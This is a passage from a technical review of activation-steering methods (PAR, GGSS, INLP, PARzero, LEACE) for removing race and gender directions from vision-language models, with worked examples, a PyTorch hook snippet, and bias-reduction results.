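PAR's contrast has the same structure, since nearly every example in the race group leads to a statement about race. The parallel is imperfect because Yuan and Vlachos added a vector instead of deleting one, and their main model had only a billion parameters. They also worked at a late layer, where activations tend to reflect the next word, while PAR uses activations from closer to the middle of the model.

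The topics of the examples can distort a direction just as badly. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this on text models in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. In the skewed set, a mean-based steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. The topic direction therefore accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length (0.849²). The vector's steering score fell by 46%.

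Deleting the topic direction from the vector restored the score, but this works only if someone has already noticed and labelled the confound. Xenos and colleagues propose a method that needs no topic labels. It uses examples of several other concepts and keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than the others do. Its score fell by only 12% with the skewed examples.

In PAR, question and image style are completely skewed, since every race example has the same question and a generated image. A cleaner contrast would use the same 256 images in both groups and change only the question, for example by asking about race in one group and shirt colour in the other. The difference between the groups would then reflect the naming of race, not image style or whatever short factual questions have in common. Ratzlaff and colleagues report no such control. To find perceived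 race in the activations, a researcher would instead keep the question fixed and change the face.

### GGSS: versions of the same photograph

Recent work on steering often uses matched examples for this reason. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs of images of the same scene that differ only in the concept, and pairs of sentences such as "an engineer is young" and "an engineer is old". *From Stories to Features* (2026) pairs stories that share a cast and plot, and notes that removing neutral components from a vector afterwards reduces confounds but doesn't eliminate them. The examples must also be matched on other protected attributes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction computed mostly from old men, which also encodes gender.

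Sun and colleagues get their matched images from the 480 face-edited photographs of REFLECT/FOCUS. To estimate race they use 40 of the 48 people, from five of the six occupations. Each person's ten versions split by gender into two groups of five. This makes 80 groups, and within each one only the perceived race changes. GGSS then proceeds in four steps:

1. The model processes each image, and the software records the visual tokens that leave the projector.
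2. It averages an image's visual tokens and scales the result to length 1, which gives one vector $y$ per image.
3. For each group $g$ it computes the mean $c_g$ of the five vectors and expresses each image as a shift from that mean, $s_{g,r} \approx y_{g,r} - c_g$, where $r$ is the race label.
4. It stacks the 400 shifts as the rows of a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

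Step 3 uses an approximation sign because vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere, and GGSS measures means and shifts along the sphere's surface. For images this similar, the result should be close to that of ordinary subtraction.

Averaging all the tokens can still capture differences in the face, even if the face covers only 30 of 576 tokens and contributes about a twentieth of the mean. The other tokens show the same clothes and background in all five versions, so subtraction removes most of their contribution. Sun and colleagues also tried computing shifts for each token position separately, which took more computation and mostly worked less well.

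The decomposition first finds the unit vector that captures the largest total of squared shifts,

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_{g,r} (s_{g,r} \cdot v)^2,$$

and then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. For race, GGSS keeps four. Within a group the five shifts add up to zero, because they start from the group's own mean. Any four of them therefore determine the fifth, and together they span at most four dimensions. For gender, with two labels, one direction is enough.

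That argument holds within one group, but the four-dimensional spaces of the 80 groups may differ. For example, a change in perceived race may affect the activations differently for a brightly lit face and a shaded one. Keeping only four directions overall assumes that the shifts are mostly shared between people. The singular values can be used to check this, because they measure how much of the total variation the four directions capture. The GGSS software saves them with the subspace.

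GGSS avoids PAR's main confound by reading activations at the projector's output, which is computed before any text enters the model. The subspace estimated from these activations therefore cannot encode that the model is about to name a race. Sun and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the estimation, which used the prompt "Describe this image in detail.", with four other prompts, including a request for a short story. The subspaces matched to within numerical precision, and edits based on them gave the same bias score.

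The remaining confounds come from the pictures. Anything that changes along with perceived race in the edited faces enters the subspace, including traces of the editing itself. Skin tone almost certainly does, which is a problem for the doctor who wants a note on how a rash looks on dark skin. The edits don't change clothing or body shape, so the estimate includes no direct evidence of what those features convey about race or gender. The race estimate also rests on only 40 source photographs. Collecting more is laborious because each person has to appear in every category with everything else unchanged.

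### Probes and iterative null-space projection

Labelled images are enough to train a probe, even if they do not come in matched sets. A common choice is logistic regression, which predicts the label of an activation $h$ from

$$P(\text{group } c \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_c \cdot h + b_c}}{\sum_k e^{\,w_k \cdot h + b_k}}.$$

Training adjusts the vectors $w_c$ and the numbers $b_c$ until the predictions fit the labels. Each $w_c$ then serves as the direction for one group. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) finds race and ethnicity directions in text models this way.

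Deleting a single probe's direction rarely removes the attribute, because other directions carry some of the same information. If both the jawline and the hair reveal gender, a probe may rely mostly on one of them, and a new probe can still use the other. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with iterative null-space projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it uses from every vector, and repeats this on what is left until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

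A linear classifier could tell male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy using their original word embeddings, but with only 49.3% accuracy, about chance, after 35 rounds of INLP. Learned directions also worked better than hand-picked ones. Ten rounds of INLP lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions based on pairs such as "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%. A test on short biographies used between 100 and 300 classifiers, depending on how the text was represented.

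Most of those directions may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the word-embedding experiments with a single direction, the difference between the two groups' means. Deleting it protected gender against linear classifiers as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP did. INLP's classifier in those experiments, a support vector machine, sets its direction from the points nearest the boundary between the groups, so deleting that direction can leave most of the two groups' points well separated. The difference of means uses every point, and deleting it makes the two means identical. For $n$ groups the method needs $n-1$ directions, the same number as GGSS.

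INLP did score better on some tests of word similarity and stereotyped association. However, Haghighatkhah and colleagues matched those improvements by deleting the mean difference and then some random directions, so INLP's later rounds seem to have had much the same effect as random deletions. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that the projection in each round also shortens the vectors, and that enough rounds would reduce them to zero. A few extreme examples can skew the difference of means. Still, these results suggest that PAR's arithmetic is sound and that the problem is its choice of groups.

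Unlike probes on word embeddings, probes on multimodal models have too little training data. Sun and colleagues adapted INLP to visual tokens as a baseline, running it for up to ten rounds on one averaged vector per image. With about 400 images and several thousand numbers in each vector, a linear classifier can separate the training images perfectly even if the labels are random. Accuracy on those images would therefore never fall to chance, and the later rounds would delete directions that fit noise. The rule of stopping when accuracy reaches chance is useful only if accuracy is measured on images not used to train the probe, preferably of different people.

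An attribute can also seem unpredictable across a whole dataset but still be predictable within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unpredictable across all biographies but predictable among nurses. In their experiments on professions, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. A multimodal model with a large nurse/doctor gap seems to need the same precaution.

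A more basic problem is that a probe can find a direction the model does not use. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a probe on a text model with 3 billion parameters predicted with 72% accuracy whether a message ended with a man's or a woman's name, even though the name had no effect on the model's replies. Deleting such a direction would make the probe fail without changing the replies.

Some methods keep the classifier running after deployment. In another baseline that Sun and colleagues tested, a classifier assigns a race to each new image, and the software subtracts the average shift for that race. An operator using this method to reduce the role of race must classify every user's photograph by race, and a wrong label leads to the wrong correction.

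### PARzero: a direction from the user's own image

PARzero, the second method in the paper that introduced PAR, needs no labels and no contrast set. It takes one image and a list of words for the attribute, and computes how to change the visual tokens to make the model more likely to produce those words.

1. The model receives the image with a prompt that calls for the attribute, and the software stores the layer-18 activation $h(x, u)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $u$ the visual tokens.
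2. The software computes how a loss would respond to small changes in $u$, and moves every number in $u$ up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. The result is $u'$.
3. The model runs again on $u'$. The difference $a = h(x, u') - h(x, u)$, scaled to length 1, is the attribute direction.
4. The software deletes this direction while the model answers the user's actual question.

Both runs use the same photograph and the same prompt, so PAR's differences in question, subject and image style disappear.

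The loss compares the model's *logits* with an altered copy of them. A logit is the score of one vocabulary token before the model converts the scores into probabilities. With $z$ for the logits and $T$ for the set of target words, Ratzlaff and colleagues give

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z - \bar z \rVert^2, \qquad \bar z_i = z_i + n_i M, \qquad u' = u + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_u \mathcal{L}).$$

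Here $M$ is the largest logit, and $n_i$ is 0 for a target word and 1 for every other token. The formula looks like a mistake. The caption of the accompanying diagram describes $\bar z$ as a copy with the *target* words amplified, whereas the formula amplifies everything else. But the plus sign in the update means that the step increases the loss, which moves the logits away from $\bar z$. If $\bar z$ is a fixed copy, the gradient is

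$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = 2(z_i - \bar z_i) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \in T \\ -2M & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the largest logit is positive, a step up this gradient lowers every non-target logit and leaves the target logits unchanged, so the targets gain probability.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: "Black" with a logit of 2, "man" with 4 and "wearing" with 3. "Black" is the only target and has a probability of 9%. $M$ is 4, so the gradient is (0, −8, −8). A step of 0.1 up the gradient gives logits of 2, 3.2 and 2.2, which doubles the probability of "Black" to 18%. In the caption's version, $\bar z$ raises only "Black", so the gradient is (−8, 0, 0) and the step has to go down the gradient. The logits become 2.8, 4 and 3. Each is 0.8 higher than under the printed formula, but adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities,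 so "Black" has the same 18% probability.

Combining the caption's $\bar z$ with the printed plus sign would make the target words less likely. Even this error would probably matter little, because a small step in the opposite direction changes the activation by roughly $-a$ instead of $a$, and deleting a vector's component along $-d$ is the same as deleting it along $d$.

The two correct versions are equivalent only if logits can move independently, but in the real model the step changes the visual tokens, which shifts all the logits together. Under the printed formula, the step depends on tens of thousands of non-target words, so much of it may reflect whatever lowers logits in general. The caption's version depends only on the target words and should give a more specific direction. It is probably the version the team ran, because the supplement's analysis also sums over the targets alone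 and the main text refers to gradient descent.

Ratzlaff and colleagues considered two more familiar losses before choosing squared error. One is the KL divergence from a target distribution that gives each of the $N$ target words an equal probability. The other is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for the individual words. If $p_j$ is the model's current probability for token $j$, the gradients are

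$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - \frac{1}{N} & \text{if } j \in T \\ p_j & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} N p_j - 1 & \text{if } j \in T \\ N p_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The team rejects KL because its gradients are small, and cross-entropy because the target words pull against one another. Yet the cross-entropy gradient is simply $N$ times the KL gradient. PARzero uses only the gradient's sign, so both losses would produce the same step, and small gradients would be harmless unless the computer rounded them to zero. (The team did run into nearly zero gradients with another candidate, based on the sigmoid function.)

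The objection about competing words is better, and it also applies to KL. Step 1 prompts the model for the attribute, so one target word may already be likely. With ten race words and "Black" at 60%, $N p_j - 1$ equals 5. A step down the gradient would lower the logit for "Black", the model's most likely next word, and raise the less likely race words. Squared error in the caption's version avoids this because it pushes every target word up equally.

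The step size $\epsilon$ depends on the typical size of the numbers in $u$. On 100 FACET images, this adaptive choice worked much better than fixed values.

PARzero's direction still reflects words more than perception. If the list contains "black" and "white", the direction may include the colours of clothes and walls. The direction also comes from a single image, so that image's incidental features are not averaged out. Because the step uses only the gradient's sign, it moves tokens showing the background as far as tokens showing the face, which may make the resulting difference quite noisy. PARzero takes more compute to run than PAR, since each image requires a gradient computation and extra passes through the model. It also needs some data, because the team used a few validation examples to choose the layer.

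### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Demographic labels | What the direction mostly reflects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | 256 images of people, 256 ordinary pairs | None for individuals | Being about to name the attribute | Differences in question and image style |
| GGSS | Several versions of each photograph | One per version | How a change of face changes the visual tokens | Side effects of editing, few source photographs |
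| Probe or INLP | Many varied images | One per image | Whatever predicts the label | Directions that the model ignores or that fit noise |
| PARzero | The user's image and a word list | None | What makes the listed words likelier | Noise, ambiguous words |

The choice of method should depend mostly on the behaviour to be changed. If a model mentions race too often, a direction for naming race is the right target, and PAR is easy enough to try first. If a model gives different salary estimates to people of different races, that direction may be irrelevant, because the answers never name a race. GGSS is a better starting point in that case, since it measures what changes between versions of the same person. A probe makes sense when there are many labelled photographs but few matched ones.

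With PAR or PARzero, an operator who holds no demographic data, or would rather not collect any, can put off getting labels but still needs them to measure outcome gaps or each group's mention rate. An operator can use labels from public image sets, as Sun and colleagues do, and estimate the direction once for each model. This relies on the public photographs resembling those that users will upload. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that unrepresentative data can leave bias in place even after the projection.

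The number of directions also comes from the labels, not the model. GGSS uses five race labels and so finds four directions. An and colleagues sort faces into seven races, which would give six. A subspace estimated from five categories may not cover differences that matter for someone who fits none of them.

Two quick checks can show what a direction encodes before anyone deletes it. The first tests whether different versions of the same person, in new matched photographs, have different positions along the direction. The second keeps the photographs fixed and tests whether questions about race have different positions from questions about clothing. If positions differ between the two kinds of question but not between versions of the same person, the direction encodes the naming of race, and there is little reason to expect that deleting it will shrink outcome gaps.

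## Removing the attribute while the model runs

Deleting an attribute direction takes very little arithmetic. The software measures how far an activation $h$ lies along the direction $u$, then subtracts some or all of that part:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(u \cdot h)\,u.$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets the fraction of the activation's component along $u$ to subtract. At 0 the activation is unchanged, and at 1 nothing remains along $u$. Ratzlaff and colleagues use this formula with $\alpha = 1$. Other methods differ in the value they leave in place of the deleted component, how much else they change, and where in the model they act.

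### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only three numbers. Questions about race produce an average activation of (4, 2, 1), and ordinary prompts produce an average of (1, −2, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the attribute direction $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$.

A new activation $h = (2, 1, 5)$ has a component of $1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2$ along $u$. The edit gives

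$$\alpha = 1:\quad (2, 1, 5) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 5)$$

$$\alpha = 0.5:\quad (2, 1, 5) - 1\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.4, 0.2, 5).$$

The third number never changes, because the third entry of $u$ is zero. Anything else that the model stores along $u$ is removed together with race. A strength above 1 reverses the component's sign. For example, a strength of 1.5 changes it from 2 to −1.

Full removal also shortens the vector, from $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.48$ to $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$. The next layer rescales its input first, so the change in length barely affects its output. But it adds that output to the unscaled vector, so whatever later layers add is now about 7% larger relative to what was already there.

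### Why zero may not be neutral

In the example, the component along $u$ averages −1 for ordinary prompts and 4 for race questions. Setting it to 0 leaves the activation a fifth of the way from the ordinary average to the race average. It also moves a typical ordinary activation from −1 to 0, even though there was nothing to remove from it.

The remedy is to reset the component to a chosen average $m$ instead of to zero:

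$$h' = h - \alpha\,(u \cdot h - m)\,u.$$

With $m = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the edit subtracts $3u$ and gives (0.2, −1.4, 5).

At full strength, each version gives every activation the same component along $u$, so both hide the attribute equally well from anything that reads only that component. They differ in how later layers respond to the constant. For example, if nearly all of a model's activations had components between 10 and 14, later layers would rarely have received a component of 0 during training.

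A contrast between men and women has no "ordinary" group to supply $m$. The usual choice is the mean of all the images, which depends on the mix. If four fifths of them show men, the reset value is much closer to the men's average than to the women's. The choice of reset value may bear on the finding by Marin-Llobet and colleagues that deleting a gender direction pushed guesses about faceless nurses towards "male". Deletion sets the component to zero, which would have that effect if zero represents slightly male in the model.

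### Several directions at once

For an attribute with more than two values, the software subtracts the component along each direction of the subspace. With directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and mean activation $\mu$,

$$h' = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(v_j \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\, v_j.$$

The directions must have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. The decomposition that Sun and colleagues use guarantees this, but directions estimated separately for race and gender are usually not perpendicular, so removing gender after race can reintroduce a race component. Suppose the race direction is (1, 0), the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8), and an activation is (0, 1), which has no race component. Removing gender subtracts 0.8 times the gender direction and leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which has a race component of −0.48. To remove both attributes, the software should first replace the two directions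 with a perpendicular pair that spans the same plane.

### LEACE: removing no more than necessary

Even a single subtraction can remove more than it needs to. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The second measures how brightly lit the scene is, and the first is that brightness plus a gender signal, which is +1 for women and −1 for men. If brightness averages zero in both groups, the group means differ only in the first number, so $u = (1, 0)$.

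A woman in a scene of brightness 2 has the activation (3, 2). Ablation sets the first number to 0, which removes her gender but also the brightness information in that number. We can tell from the second number that brightness accounts for 2 of the 3, so subtracting 1 is enough to remove gender. The result, (2, 2), has no gender signal and is much closer to the original than (0, 2) is.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the general version of this edit:

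$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu).$$

It works in three steps:

1. **Whiten.** After subtracting the mean $\mu$, the matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two of their numbers are correlated.
2. **Project.** $P$ picks out the part that lies along directions correlated with the attribute labels.
3. **Unwhiten.** $W^{+}$ converts that part back to the original scale, and the software subtracts it from $h$.

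With two groups, LEACE still subtracts along the difference between their means, but whitening changes the amount by discounting whatever can be predicted from the other numbers in the activation. Belrose and colleagues prove that, of all linear edits that prevent a linear classifier from beating a constant guess, this one changes the activations least on average, as measured by the square of any distance based on an inner product. The edit is an *oblique* projection, meaning that it does not move points at right angles to the set where they land. Earlier methods used a right angle on the assumption that it was best.

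The formula resets to the mean because it subtracts only deviations from $\mu$. An experiment on text models suggests that this reset and the whitening together matter a good deal. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input of every layer in LLaMA-7B, which raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, SAL, removes the same linear information but neither resets to the mean nor adjusts for correlations. It raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only how common each token is. Removing a protected attribute such as gender should do less damage, because language models depend on it far less than on parts of speech.

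Whitening requires a good estimate of how thousands of values vary together. Belrose and colleagues used about 4 million tokens for each model family. When Sun and colleagues adapted LEACE to visual tokens, they had about 400 averaged image vectors for race, fewer than the number of values in each vector. Correlations are hard to estimate from so few examples, which could be one reason LEACE worked very well on one of their four models and less well on others.

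### GGSS: rotating instead of subtracting

GGSS avoids shortening the vector by turning it. For each visual token, the software does the following:

1. **Separate the length.** The activation (2, 1, 5) has length 5.48 and direction (0.37, 0.18, 0.91).
2. **Find the cleaned direction.** GGSS measures how the token's direction deviates from $\mu$, here the average direction of the images used to estimate the subspace. It deletes the part of that deviation inside the attribute subspace and converts the rest back into a direction. If $\mu$ has no component along $u$, the result is close to ablating the vector and rescaling it to length 1, which gives (0.16, −0.12, 0.98).
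3. **Rotate part of the way.** The two directions are about 21 degrees apart. GGSS covers a fraction $\beta$ of that angle.
4. **Restore the length.** Multiplying by 5.48 gives (1.46, 0.18, 5.28) for $\beta = 0.5$ and (0.86, −0.64, 5.37) for $\beta = 1$.

For a token direction $p$ and a cleaned direction $q$ separated by an angle $\theta$, the rotation in step 3 is

$$\frac{\sin((1-\beta)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,p + \frac{\sin(\beta\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q.$$

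Keeping the length constant also raises the third number from 5 to 5.37 to make up for what the edit removed, even though that number has nothing to do with the attribute.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) offers some support for treating an activation's length and direction separately. In seven language models, probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 detected concepts about as well as probes trained on the original activations, while probes trained on the length alone did little better than chance. But the paper also reports that holding the length strictly constant can damage the output when the rotation is large.

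The fraction $\beta$ differs from token to token, because GGSS multiplies the strength by a *gate*:

$$\beta_i = \alpha\, g_i, \qquad g_i = 0.3 + \frac{0.7}{1 + e^{-5 z_i}}, \qquad z_i = \frac{b_i - \tilde b}{\sigma_b}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the size of token $i$'s attribute signal, the part of its deviation that step 2 deletes. $\tilde b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the median and standard deviation of that size in the images used to estimate the subspace. The gate is 0.65 for a token at the median, 0.995 for one a standard deviation above it, and 0.305 for one a standard deviation below it, so it acts almost like a switch between full and minimal steering.

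The gate is much less selective in practice than intended. It is meant to edit mainly faces and clothing and leave the background mostly alone, but GGSS computes $\tilde b$ and $\sigma_b$ from image averages, in which the differences between tokens partly cancel. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the median signal was 0.113 for image averages and 0.196 for individual tokens. As a result, 72% of tokens had a gate above 0.9 and only 14% had one below 0.4. Either most tokens carry some information about race, contrary to the argument for having a gate, or the edit changes many tokens that carry none. Sun and colleagues also tried setting the gate from individual tokens, and bias fell by about as much as with image averages.

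With the gate held fixed, rotation clearly beat ordinary subtraction on Pixtral-12B, but not on the three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues conclude that rotation matters more as models grow. But Pixtral is the only model of its size in the comparison and comes from a different family, so its design could explain the result equally well. The shortening of tokens by subtraction seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless signals are much larger in Pixtral. At Qwen3-VL's median signal of 0.196 radians, subtracting the full signal would shorten a token by only about 2%.

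### Choosing the strength

Sun and colleagues tested five strengths from 0.25 to 1.5 and kept the one with the lowest average bias for each model. They chose 0.75 for Pixtral-12B, 1.0 for both LLaVA-1.6 models and 1.5 for Qwen3-VL-4B. The choice for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna was not stable. When the team picked the strength using half of the people in the test and checked it on the other half, they got 1.0 from one half and 0.25 from the other.

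For Qwen3-VL-4B, they also measured how well the model could still name the targeted attribute when asked:

| Strength | Race named correctly | Racial gap on salary questions (thousandths) | Gender named correctly | Nurse/doctor gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 14.7 | 97.5% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 6.5 | 96% | 37.5 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 5.1 | 42.5% | 17.5 |

For race, half strength achieved most of the reduction in the gap and barely affected recognition. For gender, half strength achieved almost no reduction, and the gap narrowed substantially only at a strength where the model could no longer name gender reliably. An operator therefore cannot reuse the strength chosen for one attribute on another.

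At a strength of 1.5, GGSS rotates a token with a gate of 0.9 by 1.35 times the angle to the cleaned direction. This goes past removal and reverses the token's attribute signal, leaving it at about a third of its original size. The salary scores are consistent with this, since a separate test at strength 1.0 gave a gap of 2.4, lower than at either 0.5 or 1.5. The pattern could still be noise, because changing only the gate's settings at strength 1.0 moved the gap between 2.4 and 11.0.

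An and colleagues define strength differently. Their sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vision encoder's output with the gender units switched off, and $\alpha$ sets the mix of rebuilt and original output:

$$v' = \alpha\, \hat v + (1 - \alpha)\, v.$$

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.6 lowered the gender bias score from 0.62 to 0.50, while the score on MME, a general benchmark, rose from 1,440 to 1,454. At $\alpha = 1$, bias fell to 0.41, but MME dropped to 1,152. Part of that drop comes from the autoencoder's errors rather than from removing gender. The autoencoder learned from cropped faces and rebuilds every image imperfectly, so at full strength the model loses whatever the autoencoder failed to copy. Subtracting only the contribution of the gender units would avoid this loss, because the rest of the original output would stay unchanged.

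The strength setting also has a different effect when a method edits every layer, as PAR does. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each edit halves the component, so only 3% of what was present at the start remains after five layers, while what the last layer adds is halved only once. Half strength at every layer therefore removes nearly all of the early information, and its results are not comparable with those from half strength at a single point.

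### Where to intervene

| Place | Used by | Tokens edited | What the edit cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, last layer | An and colleagues | Image patches | The user's text, the language model's own assumptions |
| Projector, last layer | Sun and colleagues | Visual tokens | The same |
| One middle layer of the language model | Marin-Llobet and colleagues | Visual tokens | What text tokens have already copied from the image |
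| Every layer of the language model | Ratzlaff and colleagues | Visual, prompt and reply tokens | Information along other directions |

An edit at the encoder or projector changes the image features before any text token attends to them, so no text token holds an unedited copy. The edit affects only information that comes from the image. If a user writes "What is this woman's job?", the word "woman" still reaches the language model. The edit also leaves in place the learned association that makes a model write "he" for a doctor when it has no information about the doctor's gender.

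The projector also has to be the only route for image information. Qwen3-VL sends features from intermediate encoder layers into the first layers of the language model through separate modules. The location Sun and colleagues list for this model covers only the main module, so some unedited image information probably still reaches the language model.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues edited visual tokens at layer 16. By then, the question tokens have had fifteen layers to copy information from the image, and the edit doesn't remove those copies. This is acceptable for testing whether a direction matters, but it leaves the removal incomplete.

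PAR closes this gap by editing every token at every layer, including the tokens of the reply as the model produces them. It can therefore suppress a mention of race whether it came from the image, the prompt or the model's own earlier words. If the software edits only the output of each layer, attention can reintroduce the attribute and the feed-forward network in the same layer can use it before the next edit. The first paper by Ratzlaff and colleagues describes ablating "every residual", which may include the point between attention and the feed-forward network.

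PAR uses the layer-18 direction at every layer, which is a weakness because that direction may not mean the same thing at layer 2. It may well keep its meaning over many layers, since the residual stream is a running sum. Belrose and colleagues instead fit a separate eraser for each layer, working from first to last and passing the edited activations forward each time, because an edit at one layer changes the next layer's input. Erasers fitted independently on the unedited model may fail to remove the concept when they run together. Setting up the sequential procedure takes substantial resources, including up to 500 gigabytes of stored activations in their experiments, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each user.

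Which features an edit changes also depends on the model's design. In LLaVA, an edit to every token includes the visual tokens. Llama-3.2-Vision keeps image features outside the token sequence, so PAR can delete what each layer writes into the text tokens but leaves the image features intact.

No published comparison establishes the best place to edit. Sun and colleagues call their tests of other layers preliminary and advise against relying on them. The choice depends partly on the behaviour to be changed. An edit at the projector suits answers that depend on how a person looks, but an edit inside the language model is needed for mentions of the attribute that can start in the text.

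### The cost of running it

PAR's edit adds roughly 0.004% to the computation of a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Computing $u \cdot h$ takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. Scaling $u$ and subtracting it takes about the same number of operations, for a total of about 16,400 per layer and 524,000 per token over all 32 layers. The model itself needs about two operations per parameter, or 14 billion per token.

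GGSS needs more arithmetic for each token, perhaps 150,000 operations with four directions, but it runs only once for each visual token. LEACE needs about as much computation as ordinary subspace removal, because the large matrices in its formula reduce to a few vectors after fitting.

Measured delays are small too. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found that fixed steering vectors added negligible time on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports that a subspace edit to robot-control models added less than 0.1 milliseconds per step on an Nvidia A100 processor. Neither test used a multimodal model that writes text, so an operator should still time the edit on the system that will run it.

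Running the model again takes far more computation. For each new image, PARzero computes a gradient and runs two extra passes, one of which stops at layer 18. Together, these steps take about as much computation as two and a half full passes. Ratzlaff and colleagues call PARzero the most efficient option because it needs no preparation, but by this estimate its extra computation exceeds that of PAR's 512 preparatory runs after about 200 images.

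### Adding the edit to a model

In PyTorch, the usual tool is a *forward hook*, a function that the library calls each time a chosen part of the model finishes running. The function's return value replaces the original output.

```python
def remove_attribute(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    component = (h @ u).unsqueeze(-1)         # one number per token
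    h_new = h - alpha * (component - m) * u   # m = 0: plain ablation
    if isinstance(output, tuple):
        return (h_new,) + output[1:]
    return h_new

places = language_model.layers       # every layer, as in PAR
# places = [projector.last_layer]    # the projector only, as in GGSS
hooks = [p.register_forward_hook(remove_attribute) for p in places]
reply = model.generate(image, question)
for hook in hooks:
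    hook.remove()                    # the model is unchanged again
```

The direction `u` must come from the same place in the model as the activation being edited and have the same number of entries, which is 4,096 for the model in the estimate above. A quick test is to compute the edited activation's component along `u`, which should equal $(1-\alpha)(u \cdot h) + \alpha m$. Small errors can come from rounding, because these models usually run with 16-bit numbers. Sun and colleagues do the steering arithmetic in 32 bits and convert the result back.

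Removing the hook affects only what the model computes afterwards. The software stores intermediate results for the image and prompt so that it does not have to recompute them for each word of a reply, and results stored while the hook was active still contain the edit. If a user asks for a salary estimate and then for the person's age, the operator has to switch off the edit and process the image again.

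Hooks require control over the running model, which in practice means having its weights. Even with the weights, the serving software can limit access. The standard version of vLLM, a popular program for running models at scale, does not let users read or change important internal states, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which provides a plug-in that does.

At the projector, there is also a way to do without hooks. The projector's last layer multiplies its input by a matrix $A$ and adds a vector $b$. Removing a subspace with directions $V = [v_1, \dots, v_k]$ and resetting to the mean is another operation of the same kind, so the two combine into a single layer with

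$$A' = (I - \alpha VV^{\top})A, \qquad b' = (I - \alpha VV^{\top})\,b + \alpha VV^{\top}\mu.$$

An operator can save $A'$ and $b'$ in place of the originals, so the edit adds no computation when the model runs. This changes the stored weights by a formula, without training, and the operator must reload the originals to turn the edit off. GGSS cannot be reduced to a fixed matrix because its gate and rotation depend on each token. People who use a closed model through a company's interface cannot apply any of these edits themselves, so the company would have to offer them.

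## How much bias the removal takes away

Removing an attribute direction usually makes a model mention race much less often, but the effect on outcome gaps is less settled. One team reduced the gaps by 55 to 90% on average, another found almost no change with a similar method, and methods that add a vector sometimes widened the gaps.

### How often models still mention the attribute

In their first paper, Ratzlaff and colleagues estimated a race direction from synthetic images and tested removing it on the real photographs of DA-COCO. LLaVA-1.5's mentions of race fell by 65% in a count of word pairs and by 57% in a count by GPT-4o. Correcting the machine counts with human labels gave a reduction of 62%, with a margin of error of 29 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 33% to 91%.

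In their second paper, the team tested PAR on a much larger scale, generating 1.8 million replies across two models, three image sets and several methods. The table gives mentions per 1,000 replies before and after PAR.

| Images and attribute | LLaVA-1.5, word pairs | LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o | Llama-3.2, word pairs | Llama-3.2, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals, race | 790 → 549 | 235 → 46 | 1,480 → 629 | 437 → 194 |
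| FACET, race | 635 → 543 | 21 → 1 | 2,537 → 635 | 136 → 24 |
| DA-COCO, race | 374 → 274 | 82 → 17 | 1,824 → 456 | 202 → 69 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, body type | 111 → 31 | 329 → 158 | 101 → 24 | 259 → 121 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, age | 595 → 197 | 771 → 365 | 507 → 526 | 869 → 893 |
| FACET, age | 232 → 70 | 242 → 102 | 138 → 76 | 246 → 125 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, gender | 358 → 483 | 1,103 → 842 | 233 → 130 | 1,641 → 1,564 |
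| FACET, gender | 439 → 282 | 1,095 → 949 | 329 → 120 | 2,169 → 2,800 |
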